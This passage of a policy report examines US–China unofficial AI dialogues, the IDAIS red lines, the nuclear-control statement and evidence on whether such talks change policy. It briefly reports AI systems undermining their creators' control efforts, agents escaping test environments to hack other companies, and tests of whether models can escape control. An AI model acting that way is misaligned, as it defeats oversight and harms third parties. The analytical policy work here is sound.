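The International Dialogues on AI Safety are less bilateral. Four computer scientists started them in October 2023 at a country house near Oxford: Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, which convenes them, began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and became independent in late 2024. Its Chinese partners have been the Beijing Academy of AI for the Beijing meeting, and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory for the Shanghai one.

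The best-known result is from the second meeting, held in Beijing in March 2024. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
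- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines

The wording is vague. The first line allows an AI system to help build its successor as long as people approve and take part, but it doesn't specify how large their part must be. "Unduly" is also open to many readings. The scientists acknowledged that someone would have to develop tests for each line before AI systems came near it.

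They also proposed ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register AI models and training runs above a certain size or capability, and developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the lines. A country's companies could sell abroad only if international auditors found that its regulations met a global standard. Developers and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. These demands are much harder for a government to accept than the red lines. Organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) that Chinese officials who met the scientists the next day "expressed enthusiasm" about the statement, though this did not commit them to anything.

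Later statements built on this one. In September 2024 IDAIS met in Venice, at a house belonging to the Berggruen Institute, and issued its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. The statement calls for international agreements on preparing for an AI emergency. It would also require developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones, so a regulator could use the earlier list as a test.

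The Shanghai statement of July 2025 went further, asserting, with examples, that some AI systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* summarises the statement as calling for checks on models before and after release, research on systems that are safe by design, and red lines that outsiders could verify, with an international body to coordinate this. The Beijing list had largely omitted verification, which rivals need most because neither will stop at a line if it can't tell whether the other has crossed it.

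In April 2026 the group met in London and turned to the misuse of AI by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the meeting's statement predicted that within a year, groups with minimal technical skill and no state backing would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can manage now. Unlike most of what these dialogues publish, this prediction can be checked, in spring 2027. The statement also warned that biological misuse would soon follow, and called for better protection of critical infrastructure and stronger safeguards on frontier models.

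AI agents may already have crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. Kimmel mentions agents that escaped their test environment and hacked other companies. This comes close to the line, and crosses it if the damage was serious.

### Weapons testing and biology

One smaller series has discussed military AI in more practical detail than either of the better-known dialogues has published. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* describes a round in May 2024. The organiser, which the article does not name, was probably INHR, a small non-governmental organisation that convenes US–Chinese talks on AI and biological risks. The best-known American participant is Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center.

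According to an unnamed former US official who takes part, the Chinese at first wanted to talk about broad principles. The Americans responded with exercises. In one, an algorithmic mistake causes an imaginary country's weapon to hit another country's plane, killing the pilot. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident in a relationship as tense as the American–Chinese one. The country responsible would have a chance of proving its innocence only if it had tested the weapon thoroughly and could show how.

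The exercise led the group to work on standards for testing AI weapons and for investigating accidents. Neither country is likely to let the other investigate its military, so the participants tried to work out what each would need to see to believe that the other had found the cause and withdrawn the weapon until it was fixed. They planned to finish the testing standards in Thailand and then start on generative AI and chemical and biological weapons. The official described the exercise as "a big eye-opener for the Chinese", but no Chinese participant has confirmed this.

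The official also recalled that, in a discussion of acceptable error rates, a Chinese official suggested a weapon needed to be only 75% safe. When the Americans objected, the Chinese official asked whether the harm would be "One dead American?" The remark may have been a joke, but it illustrates how candour in these meetings can worsen relations between participants.

### An agreed text on the digital economy

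The National Committee's dialogue on the digital economy, held with the China-U.S. Green Fund, approaches AI from the commercial side. Its eighth round took place in Beijing in October 2025. The Chinese delegation included academics, the secretary of China's semiconductor industry association and the head of a chip company. The agreed text makes recommendations to both governments.

The delegates proposed that neither country attack the other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure with cyber weapons, and that both promote red lines for AI safety at the United Nations. They thought compatible methods of testing AI models were more realistic than identical standards. They also had trouble with the Chinese word *anquan*. It means both "safety" and "security", so an American may misunderstand a Chinese official who offers to talk about AI *anquan*.

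The boldest recommendation in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations text is for a high-level dialogue among leading AI companies and safety experts on loss of control, protected from the ups and downs of relations between the two governments. The text also asks Washington to consider easing visas for Chinese chip scientists and calls on both governments to license more chips for civilian use. It doesn't make safety cooperation conditional on access to technology, or the reverse, but an American sceptic could conclude that one was being traded for the other, and negotiators may find it hard to keep them separate.

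### Concordia AI and other contacts in 2026

Concordia AI is more an intermediary than the convener of a single dialogue series, and much of its work is useful to people who don't attend closed meetings. Its founder, Brian Tse, was previously affiliated with the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford and signed the IDAIS statement in Shanghai. The organisation has written research papers with the Carnegie Endowment and ran the safety forum at China's main AI conference in 2024 and 2025. Its English newsletter reports Chinese experts' views to foreign readers. For the May 2026 summit, Concordia AI collected the experts' published views and noted that these were not government policy but helped to shape the debate.

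At that summit, Trump and Xi agreed to start official talks on AI. Unofficial contacts continued around the same time. In March, researchers from the Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai compared the two countries' rules for frontier AI. In August, the Asia Society met Chinese participants, including government representatives, in Beijing for a Track 1.5 meeting with AI and trade on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

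Private donors fund most of this work on the American side. China Focus names the Berggruen Institute, the Minderoo Foundation and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as the main ones. Berggruen has supported both of the best-known series, so a change in its priorities could affect a good part of the field.

### Private talk or public statements?

The dialogues differ most in how much they try to make public. Brookings and CISS worked quietly from the start, partly to help the two governments gain the confidence to talk directly. Participants in their meetings can explore an idea and drop it the next day, and their glossaries let them publish without having to agree. IDAIS produces a statement that everyone signs, which gives journalists and regulators something to quote but leaves out whatever the signatories could not accept. The National Committee's dialogue combines frank talks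 with an agreed text afterward, and some of its recommendations are vague as a result.

AI companies are also much more visible in some dialogues than in others. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and the head of research at ByteDance signed the Beijing red lines, and a researcher at Anthropic and a co-founder of the Chinese company StepFun signed the Shanghai statement. They signed as individuals, so their signatures don't commit their companies. But people who build frontier models know more than retired officers and strategists about what the models can do and which safeguards are practical, though less about how a military would use the technology. In May 2026 CISS devoted part of a podcast, *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (CISS, 2026), to what industry could add to Track II, with a guest from Alibaba's research institute. This suggests that CISS also sees a gap in technical expertise.

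Veterans of official talks are less hopeful than people in the unofficial ones. Kimmel asked seven former US officials who had taken part in official dialogues with China, and six people from Track II and AI safety work, to rate twelve possible topics for official talks on AI. Both groups thought cooperation on the topics would be valuable, but the former officials gave only two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to repair weaknesses in open-source software. The Track II group was more optimistic about almost every topic. The sample of thirteen, drawn largely from one man's contacts, is too small and narrow to be conclusive. Still, the difference is unsurprising, because people who doubt that talks work are unlikely to volunteer for years of them, and the former officials have seen agreements with China fall apart.

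### Could the talks leak AI know-how?

Discussing AI safety can give away more than discussing nuclear weapons did at Pugwash, where a physicist could explain why missile defences were destabilising without revealing how to build a warhead. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), a brief for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. This makes the model less likely to do harm, but also better at doing what its owner wants, which might be writing code for a cyberattack. An American who explained the technique in detail to Chinese colleagues could be making China's models safer while also helping its companies and army.

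Guest and Williams distinguish this danger, which they call proliferation, from the danger of revealing how advanced a country's AI is. A participant might reveal this on purpose, to build trust, or by accident. For example, if an engineer mentions that a company has begun testing its models for the ability to design pathogens, listeners may infer, rightly or wrongly, that the models are getting close to it. A rival could use such knowledge to plan its defences or find a weakness, or it might speed up its own work in response.

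More knowledge may not always make a race worse. Guest and Williams cite one mathematical model in which it does, and a later one in which it does only when a small lead greatly improves the chance of winning. Governments that know little about a rival may also overestimate it and race against an imaginary opponent. Guest and Williams therefore think national security is a stronger reason for caution than the effect on racing.

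Their brief sorts topics by how likely they are to leak something. The safest are those that people can discuss using public information:

- lessons from each country's attempts to regulate AI
- good practice for developers, such as bringing in outside auditors before releasing a model
- red lines and possible international institutions
- published research on how AI might cause a catastrophe

Some technical work is also fairly safe to discuss because it does little to make a model more capable. Examples are methods for detecting abnormal behavior in a model and for preventing it from seeking power. Riskier topics include how a company protects its models from theft, what researchers have seen in unreleased systems, and techniques for improving the human feedback used in training.

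Some tests for dangerous abilities are safer to share with a rival than others. Testers checking whether a model can help make a biological weapon often try hard to get that help from it, and a rival who learned their methods would know how to do the same. Guest and Williams are more comfortable with sharing tests of whether a model can escape its owner's control, since a rival would have little use for a model that disobeys. Even these tests could help someone build more independent AI agents.

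The brief's main proposed safeguard is to discuss only public information and avoid technical detail that others could exploit. Like Founders Pledge, it also suggests debriefing participants afterwards, in case they have come away with an exaggerated idea of what the other side can do. Both are sensible, but the brief acknowledges that the first could make discussions of risk less productive, because they go better when people can describe what they have seen in their own systems. The brief does not address the risk of spying on people who attend. Nor is it fully independent of the organisers, since it thanks Fynn Heide, who runs the Safe AI Forum and co-wrote the institute's earlier guide for conveners, *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023).

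By this sorting, most of what the dialogues have published is low-risk. The glossaries draw largely on public documents, and red lines are on the safe list. But the agendas have been moving towards riskier topics. Almost every series now discusses biological and cyber misuse, the areas in which detailed tests are most dangerous to share. Biological misuse was also among the highest-scoring topics in Kimmel's poll when he combined value and feasibility, which he attributes partly to the two governments' shared interest in preventing it. The two sides can discuss safeguards and warning signs without exchanging test methods, but a convener would have to set that limit before the meeting.

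Little technical information has probably leaked through these dialogues so far. The former officials and professors who attend don't usually know AI companies' training methods, and Chinese developers can learn much more from published research and from American models. The risk would rise if the leading AI companies joined regular talks on loss of control, as the National Committee's delegates recommended. Their engineers would know far more about the dangers than the current participants do, but they could also reveal far more technical information.

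## Have the AI dialogues changed official policy?

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). This is the best case for thinking that unofficial AI dialogues have changed policy. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who takes part in talks on military AI, told NPR that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue at the Track Two level".

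The dialogues may have helped persuade China to agree to the statement, but official negotiators worked on it for about a year, and the American who led them does not credit the dialogues. There is even less evidence that the dialogues shaped the official AI talks of 2024 and 2026. The leaders' own interests and the arrival of a dangerous new model explain those talks fairly well.

### How China came to agree

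The United States had already committed to its half of the statement. In July 2022 the United States, Britain and France told the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference that humans would stay in control of their decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Pentagon made the same commitment that October in its Nuclear Posture Review, a public statement of nuclear policy. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* points out that Washington would therefore have given up nothing by making a joint statement with China.

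Colin Kahl, who leads the American side of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, was the Pentagon's head of policy when it published that review. The principle may well have passed from the US government into the dialogue, rather than the reverse. American scientists had similarly brought an existing argument about missile defence to Pugwash.

American officials were also promoting the idea in public. In June 2023 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, suggested that nuclear powers could require "a human in the loop" for the command, control and deployment of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside that November, the Hong Kong press reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of nuclear control. The experts in Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023)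 doubted that they would, and the leaders made no such pledge.

Kahl and Ryan Hass announced in April 2024 that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had agreed on the principle, eighteen months after the Pentagon's commitment. Torode (2024) reported in *US official urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control* that a State Department official urged both countries the next month to declare that only humans would control nuclear weapons. In September, Beijing declined to endorse a text on military AI from a conference in Seoul, which included the principle. Its own experts had accepted the principle at least five months earlier, so their agreement was evidently not enough to win its endorsement.

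China changed its position in the following two months, and the Americans who negotiated with it have not explained why. When a reporter in Lima asked about the change, Sullivan replied, "I can't speak to their decision-making", according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024).

In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) says the negotiation took more than a year partly because the Chinese are suspicious of American proposals for reducing risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so agreeing with the United States meant departing from Russia's position. Sullivan calls Track II talks valuable but "no substitute" for talks between governments, and he doesn't connect them to the statement. Sullivan has reason to credit the officials he led, just as Shanahan has reason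 to credit the dialogues, but Sullivan was directly involved in the negotiation.

Other accounts also point to official work. Kimmel mentions a working group on nuclear command and control that the two governments set up in 2024. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, attributes the agreement to the official meeting in Geneva that May (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*), even though Concordia AI has good reason to think well of unofficial contacts.

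The wording of the Lima statement is slight evidence that the dialogues influenced it. The Pentagon had promised to keep a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. The Brookings–Tsinghua principle and the Lima statement cover only the final decision. Suppose an AI system wrongly reports incoming missiles, and a president with ten minutes to respond orders a launch. This wouldn't violate the Lima statement, because a human made the decision. Under the Pentagon's version, a human should also have checked the report. The negotiators may have taken the narrower wording from the dialogue. But negotiators often settle for a limited commitment when they can't agree on a broader one, so they could easily have reached it by themselves.

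Confirming Shanahan's claim would require an account from the Chinese side. No Chinese participant has publicly described taking the principle to the foreign ministry or the military, and no Chinese official has said that the experts' advice made a difference. The organisers at Brookings are more careful. At an event in January 2025, they were "proud to say" that the presidents had endorsed a principle on which the dialogue had agreed, according to the transcript from Brookings (2025). That is true, but it does not show that the dialogue led the presidents to endorse the principle.

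The dialogues could still have helped. Lawfare's article suggests that the two governments had rarely talked directly about military AI before Woodside. Many Chinese experts therefore probably first heard the American case in unofficial talks. Someone who had studied the proposal for years could have assured Beijing that it was not a trap.

On the other hand, China gave up very little by agreeing to the statement. Chinese expert discussions already suggested no rush to automate nuclear forces, according to a New Scientist report, *Artificial intelligence* (2023). American officials had also been openly asking for the statement for more than a year. The claim that it was "only possible" because of the dialogues is much too strong. At a rough guess, there was a one in ten chance that the two leaders would not have made the statement in 2024 without them.

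The Lima statement has had little visible effect on weapons. In February 2026 Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute called it an important point of agreement, but wrote that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems (reported in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, 2026). The statement allows this integration as long as a person makes the final decision.

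### From Woodside to Geneva

At Woodside in 2023, Biden and Xi also agreed to start official talks on AI. An American participant in the dialogue that met in Thailand told DefenseScoop that AI "probably wouldn't have been" among the summit's seven results without Track II. The participant said the subject was so complicated that officials on both sides had to become comfortable with it before they would recommend it to their leaders.

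This is plausible, but the witness is anonymous and was speaking about the value of their own work. In PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026), Sullivan says instead that he and his Chinese counterpart "teed up" the proposal for the two presidents. AI was also an obvious topic by then, since ChatGPT had been available for a year and both governments had sent delegations to Britain's AI safety summit two weeks before Woodside.

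The resulting meeting took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation came from the White House and the State and Commerce Departments, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024). The Chinese delegation represented at least six state and party bodies. Yang Tao, the head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led it, according to Geopolitechs's translation of the Chinese account.

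The talks went wrong, according to Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. Four people who attended gave the Los Angeles Times a similar account for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), saying the Chinese treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. In public, the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI and the Chinese about American "restrictions and pressure", according to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*.

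The Geneva talks were a reasonable test of whether unofficial talks prepare the way for official ones. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had been running for more than four years, yet the two delegations still arrived with different agendas. Haste does not seem to explain this, since China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reports that the two sides' representatives had been preparing for months.

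Experts on military AI could not have settled a dispute over chip exports, but they could have warned each government about what the other wanted to discuss. Either they did not, or the officials planning the meeting did not use the warning. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and blames poor diplomatic preparation. The dialogue he belongs to was partly meant to make preparing for such meetings easier.

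### Why the talks resumed in 2026

Sullivan says he told the incoming Trump team in the winter of 2024–25 to continue the talks, but they "didn't seem particularly interested". Unofficial meetings continued throughout the next year without changing this. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. According to the Los Angeles Times story, alarm about Mythos in both capitals led to quiet discussions before Trump's visit to Beijing in May. At that summit the two leaders agreed to resume official talks.

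The administration's worries seem to have come from bankers and AI developers. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met the heads of America's largest banks to discuss their vulnerability to models like Mythos, which Anthropic itself had warned the government about. People in the industry who feared superintelligence also told the administration that talks with China were essential. Bessent said the new talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". The unofficial dialogues had discussed this danger too, but after meeting the bankers Bessent hardly needed to learn about it from them.

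Although Singer convenes Track II dialogues himself, he emphasises what new models can do and China's growing investment in AI safety, rather than crediting the dialogues. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said their results resembled his company's.

Little happened in public over the summer. On 20 September, four days before Xi was due in Washington, Bessent discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes this as part of their trade talks. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) says the Americans proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. After the summit, both governments announced an AI dialogue and a channel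 for reporting incidents.

The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Beijing calls it the "China-US AI Dialogue" (China Daily, 2026, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*). The difference may be only branding, but it shows how little the years of unofficial work on common terms have affected official language.

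### Where did the incident channel come from?

The channel looks at first like a success for Track II. About ten days before Bessent's meeting in New York, two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published their own proposals. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. Jiang worried that one country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and that the other country might mistake the reaction for an attack and retaliate. A quick message could explain that nobody had ordered the reaction. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems.

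But the idea was already circulating in both governments. On 10 May a senior American official had told reporters that the White House wanted a channel with China on AI. Two days later Xiao Qian, who helps to run the Chinese side of the dialogue, called in print for communication about AI incidents. According to the Los Angeles Times story, at Woodside in 2023 Xi and his foreign minister had shown serious interest in an emergency channel. Participants in the dialogue may have privately suggested one before then, but officials had little need of the suggestion, because Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963.

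The agreement also differs from what Jiang proposed. The Americans put it forward through the Treasury, not the Pentagon, and the two governments have not adopted the red lines on nuclear systems that Jiang and Sisson wanted. According to AsiaOne, neither government has publicly endorsed their proposals. Lonergan notes that the new arrangements have no means of enforcement or verification, and considers them confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce misunderstandings.

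China also might not use the channel in an emergency. Chinese officials refused American calls after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University argues that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans in a crisis until the leadership has decided on a response, which can take days. Unofficial talks could help the two sides agree on when to use the channel and who would answer, which may be more useful than proposing the channel was.

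The two governments planned their next exchange for November 2026. According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said at a Brookings event in October that meaningful results would include a structured, continuing dialogue and a way to communicate about AI incidents that cross borders. The governments had already announced a dialogue and an incident channel, so these suggestions did not set the official agenda.

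In its account of the September summit, Beijing also said that AI "must be kept under human control". This resembles the principle of human oversight that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams had accepted by 2024. But Lonergan notes that it also echoes the Lima statement, and AsiaOne reported that China's disarmament ambassador had told a UN meeting in June that weapons should remain under human control. Beijing could therefore have been repeating its own position without being influenced by a dialogue.

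### Advisers, institutes and former officials

A dialogue could also affect a government gradually, by changing what its advisers think. This effect is more likely to be found in China, because its experts are closer to the state. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who founded Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, urged countries to cooperate on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. Xiao and her colleague Sun Chenghao have made similar arguments in Chinese policy debates. Their views are not official policy, and it isn't known what they would have argued without meeting Americans.

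In February 2025, researchers from Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Chinese Academy of Sciences helped launch the China AI Development and Safety Research Network, China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Its members include two research bodies with direct government ties, according to China Focus. The Beijing Academy had hosted the scientists who drew up the IDAIS red lines a year earlier, and two Tsinghua scientists had helped start the IDAIS series.

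This overlap makes it plausible that the scientists' dialogues strengthened the people who built the network, but it does not show that the dialogues led to the network. Britain and the United States had set up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and China had good reason to want an equivalent that could deal with them. The scientists most worried about AI were also the most likely both to attend the dialogues and to found such a network.

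Shanahan says the Chinese participants he meets used to see their country mainly as an underdog in AI, and that more of them now say the subject is too important not to discuss. He may be right, but AI became far more capable over the same period, so they would have had reason to become more worried even without meeting Americans.

Americans have mostly moved from government into the dialogues, as Kahl, Shanahan, Hass and Edelman did. China Focus argues that people moving the other way could bring ideas from the talks into government, but its example is Jade Leung, who went from a research centre in Oxford to the British government's AI safety institute. Kissinger may have used what he learned in Prague after he took office, but there is no publicly known case of an American doing the same with ideas from an AI dialogue.

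Information from the talks reaches American officials, but nobody has identified a decision that changed as a result. Before the 2024 round in Thailand, the American team met Pentagon officials from the policy and emerging technology offices, and it planned to meet them again afterwards. Participants also pass on what they hear to former colleagues "over a beer", as one put it.

### Do the right Americans attend?

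Sceptics doubt that the American participants know the people who now make policy. China Focus argues that the experts in these dialogues work in "largely separate professional worlds" from those who brief Congress on AI. Foundations concerned with AI safety pay for the dialogues, while government contracts and donors close to the defence industry support the think tanks with the most influence on US AI policy. Even the Brookings–Tsinghua glossary, that dialogue's most concrete product, has no route into the work of the US government's standards agency.

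Their description seems too stark for the Pentagon, where retired generals and former officials still have friends. It fits the administration better. Kahl served under Obama and Biden, and Bessent's Treasury has helped lead the new talks. Several departments in Washington share responsibility for AI and national security, so an American participant with something to report may not know whom to tell. In Beijing, the foreign ministry's arms control department has a formal AI portfolio.

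Support in Washington for any talks with China on AI has also been thin. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said just before the May 2026 summit that there was "almost no support" among policymakers for formal discussions on AI governance. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property. Trump agreed to talks anyway a few days later. Because he didn't need a consensus among experts to do so, those who spent years trying to build one can take only limited credit.

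Republic World's *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves* quotes a complaint that getting senior Western figures to meet the Chinese about AI has become "increasingly difficult". Anthropic refused to give a Chinese think tank access to the Mythos model.

The texts these dialogues produce are not binding, and Chinese support for them may not extend to measures that would hurt Chinese companies. In September 2026, American AI companies called for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced models. Samm Sacks, who had recently joined several dialogues in China, told NPR that the call was poorly received there. Two years earlier, senior figures at Zhipu AI and ByteDance had signed the IDAIS red lines. Opposing AI that helps build weapons of mass destruction does little harm to a company's business, but slowing down while American rivals are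 ahead could make the American lead permanent. Sullivan says the Chinese tend to see any American proposal for limits as "a trap".

Participants reply that sceptics expect the wrong thing. Edelman says in the Brookings podcast that Track II can never claim more access than official talks, but he thinks it can offer better ideas, which governments can explore with "total deniability". This is a reasonable defence of holding the meetings, but their influence is hard to check because a government that values deniability has little reason to reveal where it got an idea.

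Talks can also be useful for the information they provide. Jeannette Chu, a former export control official at the US embassy in Beijing, says dialogue gives Washington "visibility into where China is going" (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). She was speaking about official talks, but China Focus makes a similar case for Track II, which it wants Congress to treat as "intelligence, not concession". By this standard, a dialogue could be useful even if it never led to an agreement, but only if someone in government wanted the information.

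The evidence for each claimed effect differs a good deal:

| Claimed effect | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Participants brief American officials | Documented, but with no known effect on a decision |
| The dialogues helped China accept the 2024 nuclear statement | Plausible |
| The 2024 nuclear statement was impossible without them | Unsupported |
| They put AI on the leaders' agenda in 2023 | Plausible, on the word of one anonymous participant |
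| They prepared the governments for Geneva | Unsupported, and the result counts against it |
| They brought about the return to official talks in 2026 | Unsupported |
| They were the source of the incident channel | Unsupported |
| They strengthened the founders of China's AI safety network | Plausible |
| They supplied American officials who acted on what they had learned | Unsupported |

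## Can the effect of such dialogues be measured across cases?

Nobody has reliably measured how often dialogues between rival states change policy. Historians can trace a single case through documents, but one case is weak evidence of what an ordinary dialogue achieves. The best-known statistical study concerns mediation in conflicts, and the much larger body of research on contact between groups measures prejudice, not policy. Funders could learn much more if they wrote down, before the first meeting, what evidence would count as success.

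### Why measurement is hard

There are too few rival states to measure the effect of these dialogues the way medical researchers measure a drug's effect, by comparing patients who took it with similar patients who didn't. Suppose a decade of dialogue raised the chance of an arms control agreement from 20% to 30%, which would be an excellent return on a foundation's money. To have a good chance of detecting that effect, a researcher would need nearly 300 pairs of rivals that held dialogues and as many that didn't. The world's nine nuclear-armed states make only 36 pairs, and most of those aren't rivals.

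Some dialogues also take place because relations are already improving. In early November 2023, according to The Wire China (2024), half a dozen of America's most senior retired officers met retired Chinese officers of similar rank in Beijing. Biden was due to meet Xi a week later, and Pentagon and White House officials had asked the Americans to sound out the Chinese. The two presidents then agreed to restore military communications. In a simple count, this would be a success for the dialogue, but the officers' meeting and the agreement probably both happened because the two governments already wanted better relations.

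The bias can also make dialogue look harmful. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund started its Iran dialogue because the United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations, so anyone who compared them with friendlier pairs of states might conclude that dialogue makes relations worse.

Much of the evidence is hidden because officials and participants both have reasons not to say where an idea came from, so the people who know most about a dialogue's effects are often those who ran it. Santoro and Gromoll's assessment of the US–China nuclear dialogue and Slim's review of the Iran dialogue both came from insiders. Both reviews are franker than one might expect, but a convener whose dialogue achieved nothing has little reason to publish one.

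### Böhmelt's study of mediation

Böhmelt (2010), in *The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions*, avoided the shortage of cases by studying international mediation, in which an outsider helps the parties to a conflict reach a settlement. The study counts states and international organisations as official mediators, and individuals and non-governmental organisations as unofficial ones. Official mediators tended to be the most effective, which Böhmelt attributes to their greater leverage and resources. Official and unofficial mediators could do better together than either could alone.

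Founders Pledge puts this gain at a factor of 1.2 over official mediation alone. If this factor applies to the success rate, official mediators who would succeed in 50 of 100 conflicts alone would succeed in 60 with unofficial help.

Mediators are more likely to get involved in some conflicts than in others, so Böhmelt used a selection model. It estimates how likely a conflict is to attract mediation, then adjusts for that when estimating the mediation's chance of success. This helps account for differences between conflicts that attract mediators and those that don't, but not necessarily between conflicts that attract only officials and those that also attract unofficial groups. Founders Pledge points out that organisers may choose disputes they expect to go well, and that parties who badly want a settlement may invite more kinds of help.

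If unofficial groups tend to join easier conflicts, that alone could produce the whole result. Suppose official mediators settle 60% of easy conflicts and 40% of hard ones, and unofficial help makes no difference. Officials working alone on an even mixture of easy and hard conflicts would succeed 50% of the time. If unofficial groups joined them only in easy conflicts, the combined efforts would succeed 60% of the time, a ratio of 1.2. Founders Pledge would benefit from a strong finding but calls this one weak evidence.

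Even a sound estimate would be a poor guide to arms control or AI. Two governments in an arms race lack the reason to settle that daily losses give people at war. The political scientist Eric Min, whose work features in the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *In Ukraine and Elsewhere, Is Third-Party Diplomacy Helpful in Ending Wars?* (2025), finds that the prospects for wartime talks depend on battlefield trends and that a side can exploit the talks to fight on. Researchers can usually see whether a war has stopped, whereas success in arms control may be an accident or an attack that never happens.

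If Böhmelt is right that leverage also explains why some mediators succeed, a think tank in Washington or Beijing can take little encouragement from the finding, because no outsider has much leverage over either government. Most Track II conveners also come from the rival countries themselves, so they aren't outside mediators. The Dartmouth group's work in Tajikistan is closer to mediation, because outsiders ran unofficial talks there alongside a UN mediator.

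### Does meeting people make them less hostile?

Research on contact between groups has far more data. *A Meta-Analytic Test of Intergroup Contact Theory* (Pettigrew and Tropp, 2006) combined 515 studies of 250,089 people in 38 countries. More contact went with less prejudice in 94% of the samples, and the average correlation was −0.215. Roughly, people whose contact with another group is one standard deviation above average would typically be less prejudiced than 59% of the population, compared with 50% for people with average contact.

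Tolerant people may seek out more contact, so Pettigrew and Tropp looked at situations in which people had little choice about whom they met. They concluded that self-selection didn't explain the result, and they found larger effects in the more rigorous studies.

A later review, *What we have learned since Pettigrew and Tropp*, reaches a more tentative conclusion. About 95% of the original studies had not assigned contact at random. The review found only 27 experiments, old and new, that assigned contact at random and measured the results at least a day after it began. None tested interracial contact among people over 25, the age group of almost all Track II participants. In one experiment, Christian and Muslim men in northern Nigeria took computer classes together for 16 weeks. Their prejudice didn't change. They discriminated less than men in single-religion classes, but only because those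 men had begun to discriminate more.

The political scientist Forbes argued in 1997 that contact can cure individual prejudice but not group conflict. Pettigrew and Tropp reply that many social psychologists would disagree, because people who come to like a few members of a group often come to like the whole group. This is a reasonable answer about attitudes, but rival governments may be hostile for reasons that have little to do with prejudice. For example, a Chinese general who likes every American at a dialogue may still want enough missiles to survive an American attack.

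*Track 2 Dialogues*, a 2023 evidence review by Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar for the United States Institute of Peace, reports that most dialogues seem to improve participants' attitudes. But some studies found that the gains disappeared after they went home, especially if the conflict continued.

### What specialists propose to measure

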